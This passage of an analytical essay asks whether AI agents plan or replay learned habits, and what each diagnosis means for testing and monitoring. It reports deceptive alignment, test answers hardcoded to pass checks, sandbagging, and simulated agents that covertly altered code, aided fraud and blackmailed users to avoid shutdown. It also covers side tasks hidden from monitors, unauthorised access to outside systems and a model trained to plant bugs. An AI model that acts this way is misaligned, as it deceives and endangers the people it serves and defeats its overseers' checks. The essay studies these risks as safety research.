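Planning adds another problem, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. A system whose goal differs from its developers' may behave as they want because it has worked out that this serves its own goal, for instance by avoiding further training. Such a system would deliberately pass even the deceptive-bug test. A pattern recogniser might also have learned to behave well in tests, but only in the kinds it recognises, while a planner could work out what to do in a new kind of test.

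### Harm without planning

Stored behaviour can do damage by itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how a model might learn during training to pass software tests by writing the expected answers into its code, and then do the same in real work. A new task that resembles the old ones could trigger this behaviour without any look-ahead.

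Stored plans can also be long. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained beats most people at fast chess. A language model has been trained on accounts of many frauds and break-ins that people planned, and it could follow one of these plans through many steps without working out any of them. When something blocks the way, an agent with a stored plan is likely to get stuck or repeat itself, while a planner looks for another route.

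It can be hard to tell whether an alarming action came from planning or from repeating a learned pattern. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In earlier simulations, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. They may have planned this to survive, or they may have been replaying a familiar story about a threatened AI. Anthropic believes that the blackmail by Claude models came from behaviour they picked up in their initial training on text, which later training didn't suppress enough. But the models could also have acquired a goal from the same text and planned how to achieve it, so knowing where the behaviour came from doesn't show whether they planned it.

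### Where, how far and for what

The strongest language-model agents already plan, so it is more useful to ask where the planning happens, how far ahead it reaches and what it is for. They write out a plan, carry out steps with software tools, and change the plan when a step fails. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though it was not fully reliable, and Anthropic's staff used it extensively as an autonomous agent.

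Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete and accurate. It makes only the weaker claim that if a topic doesn't appear in the text, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it beyond what fits in a single pass through the network. This claim rests partly on an experiment in which researchers replaced a model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so the exact wording probably contained no hidden information that helped it.

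Meaningless filler text, such as "1 2 3", also helps recent Claude models a little. The models seem to use the extra passes for computation unrelated to the words, but Anthropic thinks this computation can't involve many steps that build on each other.

How reassuring this is depends on how much planning a network can do in a single pass. Leela does all its look-ahead in one pass, and there is fairly good evidence for it up to the fifth ply. That number doesn't carry over to language models, which have to handle far more than a chess position, but a short plan could clearly fit in one pass without leaving a trace in the text. Leela also learned from an enormous number of chess positions, and an agent would probably need similar practice to plan a covert action in a single pass.

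The table shows what each diagnosis would change in practice.

| How the agent mostly chooses | Where good test results should carry over | Value of monitoring its written reasoning | What to measure inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| By recognising patterns | Situations that resemble the tests | Low, because the text may not affect the action | Which cues trigger the action |
| By planning in text | New situations too, if the tests separated its goal from similar ones | High for long plans | Whether the activity fits the reasons in the text |
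| By planning within a single pass | New situations too, if the tests separated its goal from similar ones | Low for short plans | Future actions and how the network values them, followed by patching |

One agent may do all three in the same task, so developers would need to diagnose each kind of action separately. They would also need to watch what the agent does, since Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a network can work out one move and play another.

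Monitoring a model's written reasoning is also only worthwhile while the model reports its reasoning honestly. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but a technical error exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward calculation in 8 per cent of its reinforcement-learning episodes. The company doesn't know whether the error made a significant difference.

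### Planning in laboratory risk assessments

In early 2026, Anthropic still treated weak planning as a reason to consider its model safer. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason to think it couldn't undermine the company's safety tests. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that reviewed the report, summarises a related claim that the model's limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out complex long-term plans, combined with the company's safeguards, should make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

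By April, Anthropic had mostly given up this argument. It thought Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task in its list of dangerous scenarios if it had enough computation, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. Anthropic relied instead on evidence that the model couldn't do so reliably and in secret. In one test, models had to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watched. Earlier models almost never managed this when they wrote long reasoning, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time.

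The difference affects what developers need to measure. The length of task a model can complete is weak evidence of whether it can carry out a hidden plan, and some kinds of harm need only a short plan. Anthropic notes that subtle *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability, may not take much step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic also lists planning as a possible cause of bad goals. Training that rewards long-term planning could in theory teach a model to seek power, even if every training task was harmless, because money, access and influence are useful for almost any goal. The company therefore checked its training tasks for goals that reach far into the outside world and for rewards that are easier to earn by gaining power. No task scored highly on both. This is useful evidence about what training encouraged, but it can't show what the model learned.

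The same assessment distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. In *coherent* misalignment, one consistent set of bad aims affects most of what a model does, as it would in a planner with a hidden goal. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only in certain situations, as a bad habit with a narrow trigger would. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous but easier to find, because more situations could reveal it.

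The distinction is not always clear. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the risk assessment Anthropic published in August, points out that the triggering context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. A careful planner would then look like a model with a rare bad habit. The August assessment counts scheming within a single pass as misalignment even if the output looks harmless. It rates the overall risk as low, up from very low in April, and thezvi quotes increased uncertainty as the reason.

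### The costs of getting it wrong

If developers mistake a planner for a pattern matcher, they will expect it to fail clumsily in unfamiliar situations. They may add training examples to correct each bad action, while the planner finds other ways to reach the same result. They may also think its reasoning isn't worth reading. Langosco and colleagues think an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal could be worse than an incompetent one, because it can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes rather than just accidents.

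Accidents can still be serious. In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The owners of those systems suffered a break-in whether or not the model had a goal of its own.

People who see a planner where there is none may spend months looking for a hidden goal or restrict a useful system unnecessarily. The mistake can also create false confidence. Someone who believes that an agent wants to help its users will expect it to stop when its actions start to hurt them, but an agent acting from habit may carry on, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted.

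Overlooking the difference can also lead developers to rely on the wrong test. In one exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put bugs into code. The model did this only after people had used it in several sessions with the same memory file. The pre-release audit, which is better at finding coherent goals than narrow triggers, missed the behavior. The system that monitors what models do in use caught it, and this didn't require working out whether the model was planning.
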